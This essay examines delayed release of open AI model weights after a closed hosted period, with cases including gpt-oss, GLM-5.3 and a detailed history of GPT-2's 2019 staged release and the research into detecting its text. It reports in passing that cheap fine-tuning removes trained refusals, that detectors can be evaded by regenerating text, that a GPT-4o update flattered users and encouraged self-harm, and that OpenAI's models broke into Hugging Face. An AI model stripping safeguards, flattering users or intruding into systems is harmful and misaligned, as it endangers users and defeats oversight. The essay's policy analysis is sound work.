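# Delaying the release of open AI model weights until after a period of closed deployment

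## Why a developer might publish weights after a closed period

Some AI developers first offer a model only on their own servers, where people use it through a website or an API (an interface for other software), then publish its weights weeks or months later as files that anyone can copy. Releasing a model in stages goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. Developers usually justify the delay on safety grounds. It can give them time to test the model and give other people time to protect themselves against misuse, depending on what happens during the delay.

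### What a developer gives up by publishing

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model's output is useful. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, has 117 billion of them. Anyone with the weights and a computer large enough to run them has the whole working model. A model has *open weights* if anyone can download, run and modify its parameters. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reserves that label for releases that include more than the weights, because most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training code.

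*Closed deployment* means access only through the developer's own servers. Every request reaches the developer, who can look for patterns of abuse, filter requests and responses, suspend accounts, and correct or withdraw the model. OpenAI (2024), in a comment to a US government agency, described working with Microsoft to disrupt several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, these groups could have run the models on their own hardware without going through OpenAI. OpenAI also withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this episode with the release of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have reversed and which people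 were downloading more than three million times a month.

Publishing the weights ends all of these controls at once. Filters are separate programs, and anyone who runs the model can leave them out. Refusals trained into the weights are a little harder to remove, but fine-tuning, a short further round of training on chosen examples, usually does it. Casper and colleagues report that, for safeguards added after the main training, the best result outside testers have confirmed is resistance to around several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. They note that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Only one competent group has to do the work, since it can post the modified model for everyone else. A developer who regrets a release can stop further downloads, which slows the spread, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable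 open-weight AI systems*, but it can't recall copies already downloaded.

A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't undo the release once it has happened. This is a reason to wait, even for a developer who fully expects to publish eventually.

Waiting has drawbacks, though, including for defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, because guardrails had kept the leading American models from helping. Researchers who study a model's internals also need the weights.

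### What the time can provide

A closed period can yield evidence, protection or income, and arguments for delay often run the three together.

Users of a hosted model try things that no test team thought of. The developer can monitor them, learn how people misuse the model and retrain it before releasing the weights. But the hosted model runs with filters and refusals in place, so the developer sees less misuse than the weights would allow. An attacker who knows that the weights will appear in two months also has a reason to wait. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy essay from the American developer Thinking Machines, therefore adds a stage of hosted fine-tuning before publication, in which customers retrain the model on the company's servers while the company can still monitor them and cut them off. Casper and colleagues expect that a developer using such a stage would leave customers'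 training data largely unrestricted in order to see realistic misuse.

Retraining during the closed period has limited value because, once the weights are published, users can remove a refusal added in the second month as easily as one that was there from the start. Evidence from the closed period therefore mostly helps the developer decide whether to publish, and does much less to make the published model safer.

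People other than the developer have to put protections in place, and a closed period can give them time to do it. *Hardening* means protection that is already in use, such as patches that administrators have installed or a screening system in daily operation, and not a paper about a better detector. The time available for hardening is the *head start*, the period during which defenders can use a capability and attackers cannot. The idea comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw often keeps quiet until the vendor has had time to fix it. OpenAI made this comparison in 2024 and suggested giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to models that could help attackers.

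*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the release decision, uses the software comparison to show how a head start can fail. Just as secrecy about a software flaw loses its value if somebody else finds the flaw independently or the vendor is slow to patch it, a head start loses its value if attackers obtain a comparable capability elsewhere or the chosen defenders are slow to use theirs.

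The comparison with disclosing a software flaw is imperfect, because a software flaw has an owner who can fix it. A model that is good at finding flaws threatens every system that has them, and no single vendor can patch them all. The comparison is even weaker in biology. OpenAI's examples there are screening orders for synthetic DNA and improving detection of new disease outbreaks, and it conceded that such measures may have nothing to do with AI. A closed period then does little more than warn people and set a deadline.

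The remaining benefit is money, because the developer decides who may sell access to the model while the weights are closed. When OpenAI put GPT-3 behind an API in 2020, it said that the income would help pay for research and that an API made it easier to respond to misuse. Nothing is wrong with having both motives, and a company that runs a paid service will probably collect some evidence of misuse. But it can also earn money for six months without hospitals or power companies becoming any harder to attack.

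The safety argument doesn't depend on revenue. What else it needs depends on the model's *marginal risk*, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what existing models and tools already allow. If marginal risk is low, evidence of that is enough. Thinking Machines published its Inkling models in 2026 on this basis. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. These versions did no better on dangerous tasks than models that anyone could already download, so holding them back would have protected very few people. The company called this kind of finding important but not sufficient, because a model that is easier to use or customise can give more people access to an existing capability. Tse and colleagues also warn that each release can look harmless compared with the previous one while the total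 risk rises.

If a closed model has a dangerous capability that no downloadable model yet has, more evidence only confirms the problem. The developer would have a reason to publish the weights later if it could remove the capability in a way that survives fine-tuning, or if hardening had reduced the damage the capability can cause. Methods applied after training have mostly failed to remove capabilities that durably, so the case for publishing such a model later rather than never depends mostly on hardening, and it fails if no hardening happens during the closed period.

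### The proposal: API first, weights later

This procedure is commonly called *staged release*, in which the developer widens access in steps, by model size or by kind of access. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) places it on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open. Solaiman describes a developer releasing a system in stages over a predetermined period and using the time between stages to reduce risk, for instance by monitoring malicious users and studying possible harms. Solaiman found no standard length for a staged release, but reports that substantial research on a system's social effects takes several weeks, often months and sometimes years.

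*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which the developer first opens an API to trusted partners or the public to learn what the model can do and detect dangerous features. The developer may then train the model further for safety, and it publishes the weights if it is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk, meaning risk to such things as public health or security whose harms can spread rapidly. The developer itself judges whether it is confident enough to publish. The paper is a catalogue for people who draft safety standards, and by design it does not state when anyone should use each measure. Gipiškis and colleagues also warn that if just one developer releases an equally capable model without restrictions, malicious users can turn to that one.

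Others have since proposed much the same sequence. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) would release research papers and the general architecture first, then an API, and finally the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for tiers of release instead of a choice between open and closed. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute list staged deployment among their measures, but their best guess is that the two most important are filtering the training data and giving auditors full access to the model, neither of which requires a closed period.

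The proposals differ most on what should end the closed period. Solaiman would end it on a schedule, and Gipiškis and colleagues would end it once the developer is confident in the model. Thinking Machines also considers whether the world is ready for the model, and does not treat publication as the automatic last stage. Tse and colleagues would publish low-risk models at once, suspend the release of models that cross a red line, and stage the release of those in between. They classify a model partly by how well society can absorb the harm at the time. If they are right, waiting can make a model safe to publish even if the model itself does not change. However, Thinking Machines lists how to measure the world's readiness among its unanswered questions.

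### Closed periods and postponements

Press reports use "delay" for both closed periods and postponements. A *closed period* starts when users first get hosted access to a model and ends when the developer publishes its weights. A postponement is a later launch. During a postponement, the developer's staff can test and retrain the model, but they have no outside users to learn from, and defenders get no head start.

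OpenAI postponed the release of its gpt-oss weights twice in 2025. It had planned to publish an open-weight model in early summer, but on June 10 its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the date to later in the summer, saying that his research team had done "something unexpected and quite amazing" (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is delaying its next model*, 2025). A month later, a week before the planned launch, he delayed it again. Gizmodo (2025) reported that he wanted "additional safety tests" and a review of high-risk areas, since weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out, and that he did not know how long this would take. There were also rumours of a late technical fault, which OpenAI did not confirm. The company published the weights on August 5. A few partners, including the telecoms company Orange, had worked with the models before then, but the public had no hosted version. OpenAI wrote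 in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) only that it might consider API access later.

OpenAI's evidence for releasing gpt-oss came from laboratory tests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The result was less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the level that the company classes as "High" risk. On most biology tests, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), some other open model already scored at or near the same level. OpenAI's argument therefore concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models already pose. For judging the worst case, these tests are better evidence than a month of observing ordinary customers. They did not help anyone else improve their defences, but if OpenAI's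 findings are right, that was not necessary. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI made the judgement alone, by its own standards, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released comparable models within weeks without presenting similar tests. They also count hundreds of copies of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed, but this objection is less damaging because OpenAI's tests had assumed that people would remove them.

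A year later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had a real but short closed period. In August 2026 the company announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Selected security partners got access during that time. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing-based group Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier Chinese laboratory that had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay. Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of good practice, though some of them work for Z.ai and the rest for Concordia. Two weeks is enough time to run tests but very little time to repair other people's software.

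Neither the word "delay" nor the number of weeks settles much, then. Four questions tell more about any particular case:

1. Who set the length of the closed period, and why? A date that suits the sales plan may also suit the defenders, but only by luck.
2. What did the developer, and anyone with early access, do in the time?
3. Did the weights stay closed until the planned date? A leak ends the head start whatever the developer had intended.
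4. What protection was in place on the day of publication, as opposed to under study or on order?

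## GPT-2 in 2019: a release in four stages over nine months

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced a program that could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs of English, and declined to publish it. The program, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages simply to predict the next word. The company feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so it published a much smaller version. Over the next nine months it published three more, each at least twice as large as the one before, and the last was the full model. OpenAI's own account of the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), gives these stages:

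| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November 5 | 1,558 million | 100% |

OpenAI at first put the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and older accounts still use those numbers.

At each stage, OpenAI published the weights of a larger GPT-2 model. None of the stages was a closed deployment, because OpenAI ran no public website or API for GPT-2. People could try the published sizes in a browser on Talk to Transformer, a site built by an outside engineer, Adam King.

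The blog post *Staged release* points out that in 2019 the term meant publishing a weaker model before the full one. Today it more often means gradually widening access to a hosted model, which lets a company learn about its full model from how people use it. OpenAI had to judge the full GPT-2 partly from how people used models at most half its size, even though its worry was that larger models write more coherently.

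### The plan came after the refusal

OpenAI's February announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), included no schedule for releasing the larger models. OpenAI withheld the trained model, the dataset and the training code, called this an experiment, and said it was not sure the decision was right. It promised only to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 out of concern that people could use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. It acknowledged that some researchers had the skill to reproduce the model and publish it, but said that withholding GPT-2 would limit how many organisations could do this at first and give researchers more time to discuss the consequences.

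OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in May, in an update to the same page that also introduced a second mechanism, "partnership-based sharing". MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revision of the company's stance. Later summaries tend to merge the February and May decisions. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford survey, OpenAI released the smallest model in the hope of gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI did want time in February, but it had not yet said what it would do afterwards.

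### What the partners received

From May, OpenAI shared the two largest models with selected researchers. By August it had four partners. Cornell University was studying how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how terrorists and extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon was looking for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was testing whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after the model was fine-tuned.

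The partners worked under a non-commercial legal agreement. According to *Release Strategies*, a partner could use the model for its own research but could not pass it on, and had to keep OpenAI informed of its work. OpenAI published the agreement in August so that other developers could set up similar arrangements.

These four partners had the closest thing to early access in GPT-2's release, but their role was to study the model. None was a social network or an e-mail provider, though OpenAI expected much of the harm to come through such services. OpenAI also chose the partners. The Stanford survey warned that auditors in a scheme like this may fear losing access if they share unflattering results, and recommended that a neutral board decide who gets it.

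### OpenAI's reasons at each step

In May, OpenAI judged that the 355M model carried more risk than the smallest one but substantially less than the full one, and that many others could already train something similar. It had considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how much of the work a human still had to do, and how soon someone else would reproduce and publish the larger models. It also weighed the demand for beneficial uses and what it could see or infer about misuse. OpenAI put no numbers on these factors and said it remained uncertain about some of them. This was an early form of the marginal-risk argument that OpenAI made for gpt-oss six years later, which it supported with much more measurement.

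By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It had found useful applications, such as code completion and grammar help, and no attempts at malicious use. It concluded that publishing the 774M model would do more good than harm. It planned to publish the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774M model changed its mind, but it did not specify what finding would do so.

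By November, other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI said it continued with the release to give other developers "a test case of a full staged release process" and to help people study how to detect GPT-2's output. It cited a Cornell survey in which readers found the full model's text only marginally more credible than the 774M model's. In the same post, it reported that the Middlebury researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Under the August plan, a partner's finding could have stopped the last stage. The Middlebury finding did not, and with no threshold set in advance, it is hard to tell what finding would have stopped it.

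### Who reproduced the full model

The day after the announcement, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated from the model's size that training it would take 80 graphics processors for a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, and trial and error might double that. A patient group could buy eight processors and finish in ten months for about $20,000. He expected at least a couple of months to pass before another organisation replicated the model.

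On June 6 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he had spent €600 to €800 of his own money and about 200 hours of his time. Google had lent him the expensive part, a cluster of its TPU chips, through a free programme for researchers. The training run took about a week. He said he would publish the weights on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

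A week later Leahy decided not to release his model. By then he had learned, with OpenAI's help, that it was far worse than GPT-2. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and his model 109, where lower is better. In his *Addendum* (2019), he doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had published. He still withheld it, because somebody might use it as a cheap starting point for a better model, and because releasing it would undermine his case for holding back.

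Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, and their colleagues released the weights of their 1.5B replication of GPT-2 in August, after OpenAI's 774M release, and described the work in *OpenGPT-2*. Neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt the training data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Google again provided the computing, which the students valued at about $50,000, the same as Howard's basic estimate. On most datasets their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 did. They argued that many others could do the same work, so secrecy protected little, and that large models were the best available means of countering machine-written text. They had tried several times to contact GPT-2's developers with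 technical questions, without success.

Most of the other developers limited what they released. Hugging Face decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model, Grover's developers did not release their largest versions when they announced it, and the startup AI21 Labs published only a 345M version of its text generator. NVIDIA trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI took this restraint as evidence that coordination between laboratories was "difficult, but possible", and noted in its August post that nobody had yet publicly released a model with 1,558 million parameters. The Brown team released a model of about that size later that month.

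### Whether the last stage still had a point

The Brown release ended whatever protection the last stage still offered. For roughly ten weeks, from the end of August to November 5, anybody could download a model of the same size with similar test scores, so OpenAI was withholding only its own copy. The Brown model may have been weaker in practice, since a similar score for predicting words does not prove that a model writes equally convincing articles, and the Brown team published no ratings by readers. But if the Cornell survey is right, the full GPT-2 was barely more convincing than the half-size version OpenAI had published in August.

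The delay worked as a barrier to the general public for about six months, but it was weaker against anybody with money. More than five groups had private copies or near-copies by August, and Howard had pointed out in February that the most serious threats would come from people who could spend $100,000 on a disinformation campaign, above all a foreign government. The delay might have slowed such a group by little more than the time it took to train its own model.

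The voluntary restraint had some effect, since several laboratories and one student withheld their models though no rule required it. But it depended on everyone's cooperation, and one team that argued publicly for publishing was enough to end it.

OpenAI still had good reasons to publish the full model. A comparable one was already available, so the official weights added little risk, and they gave researchers the model that OpenAI's paper described. The ten extra weeks of waiting are harder to defend. Finishing the plan showed other developers how to run a staged release, but by then it could no longer test whether withholding a model protects anyone.

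### The criticism, and the misuse that OpenAI saw

Howard reported that academic researchers in the field had mostly reacted badly to the February announcement. They saw nothing special in the model, which was mainly a larger version of one the same team had published months earlier, and they suspected OpenAI of keeping it secret for publicity. He thought they were wrong to dismiss the model, because laypeople were stunned by what GPT-2 could do, and showing that something is possible is often the most important step. The suspicion about motives grew in March, when OpenAI set up a for-profit division. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* quotes a software engineer who wrote that he now saw why the company had withheld the model.

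OpenAI answered that somebody had to try a staged release before the stakes were high. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that developers of more powerful systems would need past examples of how to handle risky research, and that where none existed "you have to generate" them. Some outsiders partly agreed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought the staged release had done little good because others could copy the work so easily, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had adopted a staged release for Grover, applauded the intention but questioned the fanfare. These replies don't settle whether OpenAI wanted publicity, a precedent or both.

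Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Howard said that defending against disinformation would take a broad community with the same tools, but that organisations without $100,000 to spend could not study the technology at full scale. OpenAI had partly addressed these objections in May by publishing about 250,000 samples of text for each of its models and settings. Researchers could train detectors on those samples, but only the partners could fine-tune the largest models and study the output.

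Other critics thought that people were exaggerating the danger. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called a headline about an AI "too dangerous to release" overwrought. OpenAI itself had used milder wording, writing of "concerns" and admitting its doubts. *The Gradient*, an online magazine about AI, published a defence of the company, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, in response to an open letter asking OpenAI to publish the model. The article grants that people could fake media before GPT-2, with Photoshop for instance, but argues that faking had never been so easy and that the public had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

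In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. According to *Release Strategies*, the discussion had died down by May, and the people taking part seemed to understand little about machine learning.

This could mean that the fears were exaggerated, but also that the withheld models were the dangerous ones, or that competent attackers did not discuss their plans in public. OpenAI could not tell which explanation was right. People ran the published models on their own machines, so OpenAI had no server logs to examine, and it conceded that it could not know of every threat. When OpenAI made the assessment, the full model had not yet been released, and the 774M model had been public for less than three months.

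Clark, by then at Anthropic, returned to the decision in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him on how a forecaster may be right about a risk but wrong about when it will arrive, which causes trouble if the forecast is used to justify policy in the present. Willison added that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for around $20.

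## What detection research achieved while GPT-2 was withheld

Much of the work that followed OpenAI's February announcement was on detecting machine-written text. A social network that could recognise GPT-2's output could remove fake articles and spam in bulk. Between February and November 2019, researchers published training data, several detectors and a tool for human readers. OpenAI put the accuracy of its best detector at about 95%, which is well below what a social network would need.

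### Training data and a simple detector

Detection depends heavily on how the user's settings choose each word from the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next word. Plain random sampling ("temperature 1") draws from the whole vocabulary in proportion to those probabilities, so it occasionally picks a very odd word. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely words, often 40. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, was introduced in 2019. It keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 96%, and draws from those. Top-k and nucleus sampling make text more readable by excluding odd words, but people sometimes use such words, so software can detect their absence in a long text.

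In May, OpenAI published samples from each of the four models, some generated by plain random sampling and others by top-k sampling, which picks each word from the 40 most likely. It added 250,000 ordinary web pages for comparison. Researchers also got samples from a copy of the full model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to write Amazon reviews.

Clark, Radford and Wu of OpenAI supplied a simple detector as a starting point. It counts the words and two-word phrases in a document, gives more weight to those found in few documents, and uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to classify the document as real or generated. Half of the test documents were real web pages, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

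| GPT-2 model | Accuracy, plain random sampling | Accuracy, top-k with 40 words |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| 355 million | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 774 million | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1,558 million | 74.3% | 92.7% |

Text from larger models was harder to detect, especially when it was generated with plain random sampling. Top-k text was easier to detect, partly because it contained too few proper nouns and too many pronouns. Accuracy was about 15% lower on passages of 500 characters, the length of a long paragraph. On the Amazon reviews it fell from 92.7% to 70.2%, and Clark and colleagues attributed about half of that drop to the reviews being short.

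They also tried a method that needs no training on examples. GPT-2 calculates how probable a whole text is, and the detector compares the result with a threshold. This was about 82% accurate on top-k text, which was worse than counting words. Plain random samples came out as less probable than real web pages and top-k samples as more probable, so interpreting the result depends on the sampling setting, which a platform doesn't know when a spammer posts text.

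### Detectors built on larger models

Grover's developers had a stronger detector by the end of May. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes training Grover on 120 gigabytes of news to write an article from a headline, a date and the name of a news site. Grover's three sizes matched GPT-2's two smallest and its largest. Crowd workers rated the trustworthiness of 100 articles of each kind. Propaganda written by people scored 2.19 out of 3, and Grover's rewrites of such propaganda scored 2.42.

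The team then turned Grover into a detector by adding a layer that labels an article as human-written or machine-written, and trained it on 5,000 articles of each kind. The largest detector was right 99.8% of the time when the smallest Grover had written the fakes, 98.7% when the middle one had, and 91.6% when the largest had. The smallest detector was right only 71.3% of the time against the largest generator. Each score is for the sampling setting that was hardest for the detector, which was mostly nucleus sampling that kept between 94% and 98% of the probability.

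Zellers and colleagues explained why detection is hard in this middle range by describing two traces that generators can leave. Plain random sampling drifts away from normal language as an article goes on, because each odd word becomes part of the context for the next. Cutting off the unlikely words limits the drift, but the text then lacks words that people sometimes use. Suppose the generator keeps the top 96%, and people use the remaining words 4% of the time, as the model predicts. The chance that a person writes 200 words without using any of them is 0.96 to the power of 200, or about 1 in 3,500, while the generator never uses any. A detector can spot their absence only if it ranks words much as the generator does. The team concluded that the best defence against Grover's articles was to use Grover itself as the detector.

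The 92% result depended on having thousands of articles from the generator being detected. With only a few, accuracy stayed around 50%, and filling up the training set with articles from a smaller Grover raised it to about 78%. A platform has few examples from a new generator at first. However, the Grover detector, trained only on Grover's own articles, recognised news written by the full GPT-2 with 96% accuracy.

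OpenAI reached a different conclusion in November. It fine-tuned RoBERTa, a Facebook model that learns by filling in missing words, to tell web pages from GPT-2's output. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* reports that this detector was about 95% accurate on the full model's text and consistently beat a detector of similar size built from GPT-2. If so, having plenty of a generator's text helps defenders more than having the generator itself. The two teams may disagree because Zellers and colleagues gave their detectors only 5,000 machine-written articles, while OpenAI could produce as much text as it liked.

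OpenAI's test used 5,000 web pages and 5,000 GPT-2 samples, all several hundred words long. The detector needed roughly 70 words to pass 90% accuracy, and the sampling setting could affect accuracy even more than length. After training on top-k samples from the full model, the detector scored 99.1% on other top-k samples, but 73.3% on nucleus samples and 50.2%, about chance, on plain random samples. When trained on nucleus samples instead, it scored between 94.4% and 96.4% on all three settings.

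### How well readers did

Sampling settings that make generated text harder for software to detect tend to make it easier for people to detect, and vice versa. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) used the 774M model to compare human judges with detectors based on BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa. On passages of 192 tokens (words or parts of words), the software was right 88% of the time for top-k text and 81% for nucleus text, while people were right 64% and 77% of the time. Readers notice contradictions and strange claims, which top-k sampling makes rarer, while software detects the vocabulary missing from top-k text.

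Practice also helped. Crowd workers scored around 50% even on the longest passages, while students who had first gone through ten examples as a group scored over 70%.

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presented a website that shows readers statistical clues that a machine wrote a text. It runs the smallest GPT-2, or BERT, over the text and ranks each word by how predictable it was. Words among the ten most likely appear in green, the top 100 in yellow, the top 1,000 in red and all others in purple. Machine text is mostly green and yellow, while human text has many more red and purple words. The researchers compared 50 articles from each of three human and three machine sources, including two sets from the full GPT-2. A classifier that used only the share of each colour scored an AUC of 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

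They also tested the site on 35 students, who each judged five texts without the colours and then, after a short tutorial, five with them. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%. Only two in five texts were real, so a student who called everything fake would have scored 60%, better than the students did unaided. Everyone used the colours in the second round, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

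The colour method did much worse when Ippolito and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 text and ordinary web pages, with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.56. They thought the likely reason was the choice of human texts. GLTR's test used children's books, scientific abstracts and newspaper articles, which differ from GPT-2's usual style, while theirs used the kind of web pages GPT-2 was trained on.

People reading the news don't usually check whether a machine wrote a story, so Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch asked whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible. In their first survey, a person picked the most readable outputs, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged such stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles.

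Their second survey, in October, no longer relied on people to select the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, starting from the first sentence of one *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A script removed advertisements and other stray text. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the full model.

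The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, although the full model received more perfect ratings (19 out of 200, compared with 14). OpenAI treated the small gap as a reason to publish, but the comparison covered only one news event, and the full model's best stories were better than the averages suggest. One reader of a 355M story noticed that it described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Others found mistakes and explained them away, and nobody suggested that the author might not be human.

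### Fine-tuning for extremist propaganda

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute tested what GPT-2 could do after fine-tuning on extremist writing. They fine-tuned four copies of the model, one each on manifestos by white supremacist attackers, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, anarchist publications, and Marxist-Leninist works. They then generated about 50 texts from each copy, using the same opening phrase about the greatest danger facing the world, and compared the vocabulary and topics of the results.

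The texts quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and the topic software sorted them into clear groups by ideology. There were lapses, such as a text from the white supremacist model that attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to its attacks on Islam. The study showed that the output was consistent, but not that it would persuade anyone. The researchers had yet to run a planned survey of whether experts and laypeople could tell the texts from real ones.

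The researchers also ran a small sample of the fine-tuned texts through the Grover detector on its public website. It labelled only a small percentage as machine-written, a steep drop from its accuracy on unmodified GPT-2. They concluded that detecting fake extremist text in real time remained unrealistic. OpenAI's final report in November included no results from the University of Texas's work on detecting fine-tuned text.

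### What 95% accuracy would mean in use

The test sets for these detectors were about half human and half machine text. On a real platform, machine-written posts would probably be a small minority, so at the same error rates, a larger share of the flagged posts would be human-written.

Take a stream of a million posts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are synthetic. A detector with 95% sensitivity flags 95% of the synthetic posts, which is 9,500. If it also has 95% specificity, it correctly clears 95% of the human posts and wrongly flags the other 5%. There are 990,000 human posts, so it wrongly flags 49,500. Out of 59,000 flagged posts only 9,500 are synthetic, so the detector is right about 16% of the posts it flags. Better specificity changes the picture quickly:

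| Specificity | Human posts wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99% | 9,900 | 49% |
| 99.9% | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 99 | 99% |

In August OpenAI estimated that a deployed system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, while the best methods reached the low to mid-90s. A detector with 95% accuracy would have to make at least fifty times fewer mistakes to meet that standard. A platform could reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more synthetic posts. Even a correct flag is weak evidence of bad intent, since GPT-2 also had harmless uses.

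The Middlebury researchers suggested judging groups of accounts instead of single posts. In their sample, Grover caught few of the fine-tuned texts but correctly classified nearly all the human ones, so even one or two flags per hundred posts from the same network would be suspicious. For example, if a detector catches 2% of synthetic posts and wrongly flags 0.1% of human ones, it will flag about 20 of 1,000 machine-written posts but only about one of 1,000 human-written posts. The method works only if the false alarm rate is that low for the kind of writing being checked, which a small sample can't establish.

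### What the waiting contributed

Most of this research didn't need the weights OpenAI was withholding. Zellers and colleagues trained their own generator. Gehrmann and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2 and the published samples from the full model, and Ippolito and colleagues used the 774M model once it was public. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* describes another group that fine-tuned the smallest model to write fake Yelp and Amazon reviews. Cornell's second survey needed only text, which OpenAI generated.

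The RoBERTa detector is the main exception, because OpenAI trained it on nucleus samples from the full model and had published no such samples. In OpenAI's tests on the full model's nucleus samples, a detector trained on nucleus samples from the smallest model was only about 79% accurate, while one trained on samples from the 774M model scored 95.7% and one trained on samples from the full model scored 96.0%. Outside researchers could therefore have built a detector almost as good as OpenAI's once the 774M weights were published in August, but before that they were at a real disadvantage.

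Detectors did worst on fine-tuned text, and fine-tuning the full model did require its weights, so the delay held back defenders outside the partnerships as well as attackers. Rowan Zellers complained about this in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, writing that in February OpenAI had demonstrated its most capable model to journalists but had offered researchers working on defences only a weaker one. Like Howard, he thought that serious adversaries could afford to train their own model, since the largest Grover cost only $35,000. His team gave that model to more than 30 research groups that applied for it, and in September let anyone download it.

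OpenAI's February announcement may have done more for detection research than withholding the weights did. Zellers and colleagues, who announced Grover three months after the announcement, credited OpenAI's release policy with drawing attention to machine-written disinformation. But OpenAI could have drawn attention to the danger and published the weights on the same day.

In November OpenAI published the full weights and its RoBERTa detector, giving detection as its reason for releasing the weights. This makes sense for fine-tuned models and unusual sampling settings, because defenders can use the weights to generate any kind of text they want to train on. For the unmodified model, having the full weights instead of the 774M weights improved detection by 0.3 of a percentage point. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing the detector would also help people evade it. Someone with a copy can generate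 many versions of a message and post only one that passes. If the detector catches 95% of them, this takes 20 attempts on average, which is very little effort. Keeping the detector secret would avoid this problem but would stop outside researchers from looking for its flaws.

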